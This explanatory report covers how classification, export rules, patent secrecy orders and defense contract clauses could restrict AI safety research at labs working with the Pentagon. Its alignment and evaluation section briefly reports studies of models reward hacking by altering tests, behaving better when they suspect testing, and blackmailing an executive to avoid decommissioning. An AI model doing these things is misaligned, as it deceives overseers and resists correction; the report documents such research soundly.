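# Classification of AI safety research at labs that do defense work

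## What classification is and which safety research it could reach

The US government classifies information when its disclosure could damage national security, and restricts it to people with a clearance and a need to know. AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and how to tell when they don't. Until recently, classification rarely affected this research. Many safety researchers work for the companies that build the largest models, and anyone could read what they published. Those companies now supply models to classified military networks. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, summarized in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, orders agencies to adopt the newest models from several vendors faster and to build high-security computing sites to run them.

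As labs do more defense work, some of their safety research may move with their models into classified or otherwise restricted channels. Whether this happens and whether it would make AI safer are separate questions, because the harm doesn't depend only on how much research moves. Restricting a large amount could do little harm, while restricting a small amount could do more if it were the research other developers most needed.

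Most leading American developers are now defense-linked, meaning that they have contracts to build, adapt or test models for military or intelligence agencies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies with deals for the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, the maker of Grok, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Senator Warren's office, 2026). It is less clear whether Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts as defense-linked. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to allow uses in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An appeals court upheld that label 2–1 in September, though a San Francisco judge had struck down a parallel one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s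 blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, and the full court had not ruled as of November 20 (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Yet in June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA).

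### Levels, clearances and compartments

*Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that Congress has legislated on parts of classification, but executive orders have typically determined who may classify information, at what levels, who gets access and how it is declassified. President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in 2009, and its text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. The order has three levels, which differ only in the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official classifying the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. If the official has significant doubt about the need to classify, the information must stay unclassified, and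 if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to read classified information. The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that their job requires that specific information. For research, need to know may be more restrictive than clearance. If two safety researchers at rival labs both hold Top Secret clearances and study the same failure in similar models for different agencies, neither has an automatic right to see the other's results, or even to learn that the other project exists.

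Some classified information is restricted further, in what the order calls special access programs and people who work with them call compartments. Only a few senior officials can create one, and they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Even the office that oversees classification across the government may have access only through its director and one other employee, or through the director alone for the most sensitive programs.

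Classification also carries over into new documents, because anyone who summarizes or extracts classified material has to copy its markings. A safety paper with one paragraph drawn from a Secret test therefore becomes Secret, unless its authors can move that paragraph into a classified addendum. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that they don't reveal separately. For example, a government table of where a dozen models fail could in principle be classified even if it was assembled from a dozen unclassified reports.

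Classification expires after ten years by default, and after as many as 25 in more sensitive cases. Ten years is a long time in AI research. As of late 2026, the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, is less than ten years old.

Some limits in the order bear directly on science. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or to spare an agency embarrassment, so a bad test score is not classifiable merely for being bad. Nor may they classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security." Much hangs on "clearly." The subjects open to classification include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to it. A study of why chatbots flatter their users looks safely outside. A study of why the model that briefs a naval commander flatters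 the commander looks like a vulnerability, and it might be the same study of the same model. (Whether officials can reach work that a private lab did with its own money depends on further rules about who controls the information.)

People who hold classified information can challenge its status, and agencies have to protect them from retribution for doing so. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but this is hard to do for a document they don't know exists.

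### Restrictions that stop short of classification

Research can become unavailable to the public without being classified. A controlled channel is any route that limits who may see unclassified research. The main channels work differently from classification and from each other.

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Who may see the material | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An authorized federal official | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know | The government |
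| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | A federal agency, where law or policy requires protection for government-related information | People with a lawful government purpose, cleared or not | The agency |
| Export control | Usually the Commerce Department | Americans and permanent residents; other foreign nationals may need a license | The department |
| Company secrecy | The company, mostly through nondisclosure agreements | Whomever the company chooses | The company, any day it likes |

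Export controls can apply inside a lab, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. In June 2026 the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export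 restrictions*. None of this required classifying the models, but such an order can cut foreign members of a safety team off from the models they are meant to study.

### Alignment, interpretability and evaluation

Three kinds of safety research matter here, and *Off Target* (2026) describes recent work in each. It is a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on what misbehaving models would mean for national security.

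Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much current training rewards a model for completing tasks, and models sometimes collect the reward without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that check their code. This is called reward hacking. Experiments in 2025 found that a model that learns to cheat in this way can become more prone to sabotage and deception in unrelated settings. Researchers found that they could prevent this by framing the cheating as acceptable during training. The model may still cheat, but it no longer learns to treat cheating as breaking the rules, and the wider misbehavior does not follow. Developers can then address the cheating separately through the instructions they give the model in use.

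Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to learn how they produce its behavior. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed signs of treating its input as a test more than 80% of the time on some misalignment evaluations, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. This makes the scores harder to rely on, because a model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Anthropic's researchers found the internal activity associated with this behavior, and when they inhibited it, the model misbehaved more often.

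An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In June 2025 Anthropic put leading models in charge of email at a fictional company, where each model could read that an executive planned to decommission it and was having an affair. Models from several developers regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenario contrived, with some justification, and the researchers conceded that a real deployment would rarely combine so many cues. CNAS replies that misbehavior in a contrived setting is still a failure and weakens any assurance about less contrived settings.

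Anthropic published these findings while its models were going into military systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes Claude as already deeply intertwined with those systems before the dispute began. So a lab can do defense work and still publish safety research openly, at least when the research concerns a general-purpose model.

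If any safety research is classified, research on models adapted for the military will probably be first. The think tank CNAS points out that a defense model has to do things that ordinary alignment training discourages, such as withholding information from users who lack the clearance for it, or deceiving an adversary. Researchers have to work out how to train a model to do these things in authorized settings without also doing them elsewhere. CNAS also recommends test environments that closely copy national security systems, and exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its own operators. Little of this work seems likely to be presented at a machine learning conference.

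### Five things a lab could keep secret

"AI research" is too broad a category for judging secrecy. A lab could keep at least five different things secret, and different people could benefit from each or use it to do harm.

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Independent researchers would gain from them, because many interpretability methods need direct access to a model's internals, while a thief could run the model with its safeguards stripped out.
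- Capability methods are the recipes for making models stronger. Rival developers and universities would learn from them, and so would a hostile government trying to catch up.
- Safety methods are techniques for making models behave, or for catching them when they don't. Every developer of powerful models could use them, foreign ones included, but someone trying to defeat a safeguard could read the same description as a guide.
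- Test questions let outside evaluators repeat a test and check the score. A developer could also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and in biology or hacking the questions themselves may give useful hints to an attacker.
- Test results tell customers, legislators and soldiers how far they can trust a system. They can also tell an attacker where it breaks.

The argument from theft is strongest for model weights and capability methods. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary on models that companies hold back from release, put the cost of a frontier training run at close to a billion dollars, so stealing a finished model looks cheap by comparison. Methods leak too, as in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models.

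That argument applies poorly to safety methods, which one would often want a rival to copy. But some safety methods can also be misused. If researchers can find and inhibit the part of a model associated with suspecting a test, others may be able to do the same to the part associated with refusing a dangerous request.

Published test questions may end up in the next model's training data. According to CNAS, there is some evidence that texts about misbehaving AI in the training data, including safety researchers' own discussions of the problem, make models misbehave more. Even a researcher who favors openness therefore has a reason, unrelated to adversaries, to hold some material back.

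A result can often be split into a part that may need classification and a part that can be public. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press in June 2026 that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, and Senator Mark Warner had already told a hearing that the model got into almost all of those systems within hours. The list of vulnerabilities is a very clear candidate for classification. But the fact that a commercial model could find them matters to everyone who runs a network, and it became public through the remarks of the official and the senator.

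### The comparison with present practice

Companies already keep much of this to themselves. Models spend months inside a lab before release. A commentary in AI Frontiers gives the example of an OpenAI system that reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition in 2025, months before its planned public release. The commentary argues that the public, policymakers and third-party auditors cannot see the dangers of such models during that time. CNAS makes a similar complaint from the buyer's side, that an outsider can hardly judge whether a developer's alignment work is adequate. Classified safety research should therefore be compared with what labs publish and withhold today, because comparing it with a fully open science would overstate what there is to lose.

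When a finding is classified, the government decides whether to release it. A company that withholds an unclassified finding can release it at any time, perhaps because a competitor has published something similar or because its researchers want the credit. An employee who talks about a classified finding risks prosecution as well as losing their job.

Classification could also give some research more readers. Suppose a lab discovers a serious failure in an internal model and tells nobody. If it had made the same discovery during classified work for an agency, at least some cleared officials would see it. Classification therefore removes nearly all the readers of work that would have been published, but it may add a few for work that the company would have kept to itself. Neither classification nor company secrecy does much for outside scrutiny, meaning checks by people who are independent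 of both the developer and the agency using the system, unless the government clears such people and gives them access.

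## How the law can make a private lab's research secret

The US government has no general power to classify private research because it looks dangerous. Officials have several narrower powers, most of which depend on something the lab did first, such as taking a defense contract, filing for a patent or getting security clearances for its staff. Labs with deep defense ties have usually signed agreements that let the government decide what to keep secret. A lab that has done none of these things keeps control of most of what it learns, though rules on nuclear weapons information and exports still apply.

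### Information the government owns or controls

Executive Order 13526, still the governing order on classification in late 2026, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone else produces for it. "Control" here means the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so an agency can't gain control of a lab's paper just by wanting it to stay unpublished. If a company studies its own model with its own money, the order doesn't cover the results, even if they are alarming.

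This changes once the company works for an agency. The order, as published by the White House, covers contractors, licensees and grantees who have no power to classify. If they produce something they believe needs classification, they must protect it accordingly and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. So the first person to suspect that a safety result should be secret may well be the researcher who found it. For work that is already classified, the agency often decides in advance by issuing a classification guide, which lists the kinds of facts that need markings, and the lab's staff apply it.

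The law is less clear when research has mixed funding. Suppose a lab funds work on a monitoring method itself for two years, then finishes it under a six-month defense contract. The words "produced by or for" don't settle how much of the method the government can classify. The contract's terms on ownership and data rights would probably matter a lot, so the lab has good reason to record what it already had before the contract began.

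The order bars classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security, but this protection is limited because the agency that wants the secrecy first decides whether it applies. People with access to the information can challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to an interagency panel. But this procedure doesn't cover documents that an author must submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement. A president can also rewrite the order without Congress's approval.

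### Restricted Data

Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and nobody has to decide to classify it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes the definition, which covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The Act applies even to companies and universities that have never dealt with the government.

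The definition of Restricted Data affects one small area of AI safety research, which is testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. An evaluator has to question the model and judge its answers, and both a correct answer and the answer key may be Restricted Data. The better the test, the more likely it is that an ordinary lab cannot lawfully hold it. Alignment and interpretability methods fall outside the definition unless they contain nuclear information.

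The Department of Energy decides what to remove from the category, and since 1954 the test has been whether release would create an undue risk to the common defense and security. A researcher can ask the department to declassify something, or can fight an injunction or criminal charges in court. Charges are rare. Mark and Scher note that even when a leak includes nuclear data, prosecutors often use the Espionage Act, the general statute against disclosing defense secrets, and that a public trial may expose more than the leak did.

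### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closest to a standing peacetime power over ordinary private research. It takes effect when an inventor files a patent application, which patent office staff screen for sensitive subjects and may pass to defense agencies. If the head of an interested agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, according to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025). The order can apply even if the government neither funded the work nor owns any of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page.

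Inventors can't easily predict what will lead to a secrecy order, because the current list of sensitive subjects is classified. For *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, Nestor (2026) had to go back to 1971 to find a list without heavy redactions. The 1971 list included chemical warfare agents, but also solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable rafts.

Some secrecy orders only restrict exports and let the inventor keep sharing the invention for legitimate business purposes. The most severe require secure storage and forbid all disclosure. A peacetime order lasts a year, and the patent office must renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires secrecy. An order in force during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends, as Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950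 kept orders in force without annual renewal until 1979. Anyone who knows of an order and willfully breaks it faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the inventor can lose the patent and any claim to compensation.

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in fiscal 2020. The Navy sponsored 168 of them. Of the new orders, 145 were the export-control type and 94 covered classified material. None were imposed on private inventors, compared with 25 in fiscal 2023 and one in fiscal 2022. For fiscal 2025, the video *Your patent sucks* gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 on private inventors. Outsiders can't tell how many orders concern AI, because the published counts don't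 sort them by subject.

An inventor can petition the patent office to lift a secrecy order, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may have to do so without knowing why an agency objected. Compensation is available in principle, but the inventor has to prove a loss, and it is hard to prove that customers would have bought an invention they couldn't be shown. If the two sides don't settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest.

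Free speech challenges to secrecy orders have made little progress. Nestor searched two legal databases and found only two relevant cases. In one, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force after their secrecy order ended. The Air Force persuaded the court that the restriction on their speech was a past injury, so they had no standing to seek a ruling that it was unconstitutional. They later settled for $63,000. Inventors can't discuss their invention while an order is in force, and it may be too late to challenge the order after it ends. Nestor thinks the Act may well be constitutional overall, but that some private inventor could have a strong case against its use on them if a court heard it.

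Labs can easily avoid the Act by not filing patent applications for their safety research. Most alignment and interpretability work appears as papers, and American law gives inventors a year after publishing to seek a patent. Nestor argues that exceptions of this kind have weakened the Act, since an agency has little reason to order secrecy for something already public. A technique that a lab wants to own and sell, such as a monitoring tool, is more exposed to a secrecy order if the lab files before it publishes.

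### Export controls and fundamental research

Export rules apply to information based on what it is and who receives it, whether or not the government paid for the work. The Commerce Department administers the rules for technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department administers those for arms and related technical data. Both sets of rules cover disclosures to foreign colleagues inside the United States.

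The Commerce rules do not cover published information, or unpublished technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The regulations define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must also have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research at a company lab can qualify, and much published safety research presumably does.

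The exemption is easy to lose. Researchers can let a sponsor check a draft for the sponsor's confidential data, or delay publication briefly to protect a patent, but their work doesn't qualify while the sponsor has a general veto over publication. The exemption also covers only the results of research, not its inputs, so a team that plans to publish everything may still need a license before a foreign colleague can handle controlled model weights. The State Department's arms rules are stricter because their exemption covers only accredited American universities. A company that studies how a targeting model fails can't claim it if the results count as technical data about a weapon.

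A lab can ask the Commerce Department for a ruling on how the rules apply to its technology, and can appeal the ruling within the department. Congress has exempted these decisions from most of the usual court review, but the lab can still bring constitutional claims.

The idea that the government should either classify research or leave it alone comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985. Officials had worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and some wanted to restrict unclassified work. The directive rejected most such restrictions. Under it, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should control federally funded research by classifying it. An agency should decide whether classification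 is necessary before it awards the money. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001.

The directive can give substantial protection to a university group with a defense grant, but it gives an AI company less. It defines fundamental research partly by contrast with proprietary research and industrial development, and studying a product to make it fit for sale looks a lot like industrial development. It also leaves room for statutory restrictions, including export law. Because the directive is a statement of executive policy, a researcher who is denied its protection has little basis for a court challenge.

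### Approval clauses in contracts

For much defense-linked work, the important restriction is a clause in the contract. The Defense Department's standard version is DFARS 252.204-7000, from its supplement to the federal procurement rules. Contracting officers use it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be unsuitable for public release. Under the clause's long-standing wording, a contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract or a related program to anyone outside its organization without the contracting officer's written approval. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the release. It must also impose a similar rule on its subcontractors, so a small evaluation firm working for a large lab could be restricted too.

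There are two exceptions. A lab can release information that is already in the public domain. It can also release the results of a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research under NSDD-189, provided that the project involves no protected defense information. A lab that wants to publish safety results from a defense contract should therefore ask for that determination while it is still negotiating, because it will have less bargaining power afterward.

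The clause doesn't automatically bind every defense deal. The Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created to let companies avoid most of the ordinary procurement rules. In these agreements, an approval requirement applies only if the parties write one in. A lab with bargaining power might keep a broad right to publish, or it might accept terms stricter than the standard clause. Outsiders would struggle to find out which, because they can't look up negotiated terms the way they can the standard clause. (What is known of the actual AI contracts is in the next section.) Classified information stays protected under either kind of deal.

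Courts don't enforce every clause that requires government approval before publication. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington sided with Stanford University, which had refused to let a health agency decide whether it could publish preliminary results from artificial heart research. The judge found the clause too vague and too broad, and rejected the argument that the government could impose it simply because it was paying for the research. That was a trial court ruling about medicine, and a defense agency would have better arguments. Still, the ruling suggests that a lab may keep some constitutional objections to an approval clause even after signing it.

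### What cleared researchers sign

A researcher who accepts a clearance also accepts personal duties that outlast both the project and the job. The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, during or after his employment. He then published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, 6–3, and awarded the government his profits from the book. It held that Snepp had broken a duty of trust by skipping the review, regardless of whether the book contained classified information.

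How far secrecy obligations reach into an AI lab depends on which agreements its staff have signed. The standard agreement for classified access forbids signers to disclose classified information and requires them to check with an official if they are unsure whether something is classified. The agreement for intelligence compartments is broader, and requires signers to submit for security review any writing, including fiction, that contains or purports to contain compartmented information, or that describes activities that produce or relate to it. A researcher who once worked on a Secret logistics project therefore has much more freedom to publish than one who spent a year inside the NSA.

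Reviewers are supposed to remove only properly classified material, and an author who disagrees can sue. Delays may matter more than deletions, because a safety paper can go out of date during review. Five former officials sued four agencies over vague standards and long delays in their review systems, but a federal appeals court rejected their case in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021).

Prepublication review also affects work outside the classified project, because researchers carry what they know from job to job. If a lab's best interpretability researchers have all signed the broader agreement, some of the lab's public work may also need government review, and a cautious author may drop a paragraph to avoid the wait.

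### Whether Congress could classify AI research

None of these powers lets an official classify an independent lab's alignment paper based on its subject. Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine what a scheme to do that would require. Both organizations are concerned with risks from advanced AI. Mark and Scher describe legal obstacles to such a scheme even though they consider classifying dangerous AI research sound policy.

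Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could classify private AI research. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has expected agencies to point to clear authorization from Congress before deciding questions of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no such authorization here. The most likely substitute is the Defense Production Act, which President Joe Biden used in 2023 as a basis for an AI order that has since been revoked. But that Act exists to secure supplies for national defense, and they doubt that a court would let a president use it to restrict what people publish.

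A president might argue that the power to classify comes from the office of commander in chief, and the Supreme Court said something close to this in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). But *Egan* was about who may see the government's own secrets, and applying it to a paper that the government neither paid for nor owns would extend the ruling considerably.

Legislation alone would not be enough, because the scheme would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it is published, which courts presume unconstitutional. In their view, the restraint occurs when the government enforces the label, as it tried to do in 1971 when it asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. They argue that the government could win only by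 proving that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused no destruction comparable to that of nuclear weapons, so the risk would look speculative to a judge.

The standard is somewhat less settled than this suggests, because those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. The Court's own short, unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden.

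*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the main case in which the government persuaded a court to block publication on national security grounds. A magazine planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer, Howard Morland, had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but blocked it because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. No higher court ruled on his decision, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

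*Progressive* fits Mark and Scher's view that legislation matters. Warren could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which provides for injunctions, whereas no statute had authorized the order the government wanted in 1971. The case fits less well with their account of how much harm the government must prove, because the harm from possibly speeding up a foreign weapons program is neither immediate nor certain. If Congress passed a narrow law on, say, methods for building AI that can design pathogens, and backed it with solid evidence, a judge might follow Warren and accept a risk of harm instead of requiring certainty. One can also read *Progressive* as a case specifically about hydrogen bombs, whose destructive power needed no proof.

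*Bernstein* supports more protection for speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export license. A federal trial court held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, but limited its ruling to code that people read and write to exchange ideas. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. *Bernstein* is therefore persuasive authority at most, and Mark and Scher treat it that way.

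Under the reasoning in *Bernstein*, interpretability papers and the training algorithms that researchers discuss with one another have a strong claim to protection. Model weights have a weak claim because nobody reads them. Software tools fall in between. Since *Bernstein*, courts have often upheld software rules aimed at what the code does. If a lab releases a program that finds and removes a model's refusals, the government could try to regulate the program but not the paper released with it.

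The best counterargument to Mark and Scher may be the Invention Secrecy Act. For more than 70 years it has let officials silence private inventors by administrative order, without first proving anything to a judge, and no court has struck it down. A similar law for AI research could last as long if its secrecy made it equally hard to challenge. Government lawyers would also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful dispute resolution for designated terrorist groups, with no proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher use *Holder* to defend licensing for the release of models, but the same argument could be used to restrict research. However, a lab that posts a paper on its website is not asking the government for something, as patent applicants do, or seeking to work directly with terrorists, as the groups in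 *Holder* did.

All of this concerns research that makes AI more powerful, the kind Mark and Scher mean when they compare algorithmic advances to nuclear science. A ban on publishing safety research would be harder to defend. The government would have to persuade a judge that publishing a method for making models more honest, or for detecting when they lie, will cause grave harm. It could perhaps do so for a technique that defeats the safeguards on every major model, but it has no obvious case for most alignment research.

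### One finding in three settings

Anthropic found that a model misbehaves more when researchers inhibit the activity that goes with suspecting it is being tested. How much control the government has over a finding like this depends heavily on where the researchers made it.

If a lab's researchers make a finding with company money and a model that anyone can buy, the executive order on classification doesn't apply, because the government neither owns nor controls the result and nobody produced it for an agency. Nuclear secrecy law doesn't apply either, because the finding contains no nuclear information. The government can impose a secrecy order only if the company files for a patent. If the researchers are free to publish and intend to, the finding also falls outside the Commerce Department's export rules. An author who once signed the broader clearance agreement might have to submit the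 draft for review if it touches on compartmented work. Otherwise the company decides whether to publish, and it may refuse for commercial reasons. An official who wanted to stop the paper would have to ask for cooperation or go to court, where the government would have to meet the heavy burden set in the Pentagon Papers case without a statute to support it.

Now suppose the same team makes the finding under a defense prototype agreement, using unclassified prompts on a version of the model adapted for an agency. The standard DFARS clause applies only if the parties include it, so assume they included it or a similar clause. The team now needs approval to publish, and because it accepted that restriction, the work probably no longer counts as fundamental research under the export rules. If the technology is controlled, a foreign colleague may need a license to see the results. The agency can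 also classify the finding, because the lab produced it for the government and a way to make a military model misbehave is a vulnerability in a system relating to national security.

The team could have protected itself by asking at the start for a written determination that the project was fundamental research. It could also have made the finding on the commercial model first, with the company's money, and used the agreement only to check whether the adapted version behaves the same way. The company could then have published the general result and would have needed approval only for the result on the military version.

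Last, suppose the team works on a classified network and uses classified prompts, perhaps real intelligence reports, so the finding starts out inside the classified system. The prompts' markings carry over to anything drawn from them, and a record of what the model computed while it processed a secret report may well reveal something about the report. The general claim, that such activity exists and that inhibiting it changes behavior, might contain nothing secret, but the researchers can't decide that themselves. An official must separate the general claim from the rest, and if the researchers publish without permission, they risk losing their clearances and perhaps being prosecuted.

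An uncleared colleague could make the same discovery on the public model and post it the next day. The government would have no claim on that paper, as long as nobody had given the colleague a hint. The cleared researchers would still need permission to publish their own version, because information doesn't lose its classification when someone else discovers it independently. They might not even be allowed to tell the colleague that the result also holds for the model on the classified network.

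## What defense contracts and presidential directives already keep from view

How much a lab may publish about its defense work depends largely on its contracts, and outsiders can now read parts of some of them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published by The Intercept in September 2026, describes more than 400 pages of contract paperwork between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government blacked out much of the text before releasing them. The other main document is NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, which is public but provides for a classified annex.

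### The 2025 prototype agreements

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded each of the four companies an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). That ceiling is a poor guide to actual spending, since OpenAI's award started with just under $2 million, according to the contract-tracking site HigherGov. OpenAI's award is an "other transaction" agreement, so the Pentagon's standard approval clause doesn't apply automatically.

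The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting." All four agreements also provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the labs benchmark datasets, which are sets of test tasks for scoring models, for military uses. It may also brief them on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for AI. The labs brief the Pentagon on how well their newest models perform, what people may soon use them for and where the technology is heading. They also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join tabletop exercises that simulate real-world crises. Google agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, in both unclassified and classified settings.

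Under the agreements, the military briefs the labs partly "to inform development / release of technologies." These briefings could affect a lab's general research. If a lab delays a commercial model or trains it differently because of something its staff heard in a classified briefing, it may be unable to explain the decision fully in public. The Intercept's account doesn't show that this has happened, but the agreements make it possible.

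The labs also promised "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which they predict what dangers their next models might bring. The stated reasons are the labs' experience in such forecasting and the Pentagon's wish to avoid strategic surprise. This is the closest thing in the released text to the labs' own safety work, in which they already try to predict a new model's risks before releasing it. The Pentagon may now hear some of those predictions before the public does, or hear more detailed ones, which could be an improvement if the lab would otherwise have told nobody.

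Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts have had little evidence behind them and tend to emphasize risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. She sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the dangers of their own products, and would prefer independent assessments. Her objection applies to published forecasts too, but other researchers can criticize those, while a weak forecast in a closed briefing may go unchallenged if the officials present lack the expertise to question it.

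### What the government blacked out

Later versions of the agreements added items that the labs had to deliver. The government redacted the descriptions of these items, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A redaction may therefore cover a classified task or a technique that the company doesn't want its competitors to copy. Because a redaction alone doesn't show that the text is classified, the number of redacted pages is a poor measure of how much safety research has been classified.

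The most important redactions are in the February 27, 2026 amendment that extended OpenAI's agreement to classified networks. The government blacked out all the text under the heading "System Oversight." The section could cover OpenAI's right to monitor its models, the Pentagon's right to inspect them, or a procedure for reporting failures. Any of these would matter a lot for safety research, but readers can't tell which it is from the heading alone.

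The documents from Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but that doesn't show that those companies accepted weaker terms. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release their contracts for classified networks, which may well include an oversight section.

Heavy redaction also extends beyond the leading labs. 404 Media reports in *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than $100,000 and answered the outlet's records request with whole pages of redactions.

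OpenAI's own account of the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), fills in some of what the government blacked out. It says the company runs the models in the cloud and keeps full control of the safeguards around them, including classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It also says that engineers with clearances would help the government use the models, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." In March, OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance and explained that the NSA and other military intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported that the new terms were still unsigned the next day.

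The phrase about alignment researchers is the clearest public sign that a leading lab's safety staff work inside classified deployments. There they could see things that outsiders can't study, such as which military requests the model refuses, or whether it behaves differently when it handles real intelligence. OpenAI expects them to help improve its systems over time, so some of what they learn may reach its other models even if they can't publish it. But this is OpenAI's description of its own contract, and outsiders can't check it because they can't read the oversight section.

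### The wording on refusals

The most disputed redacted text concerns what the documents call "Mission Models." OpenAI had offered the government custom models for national security since June 2025. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a version of the contract, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine Mission Models, defined in the text as models designed for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates."

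OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier Pentagon draft and said OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

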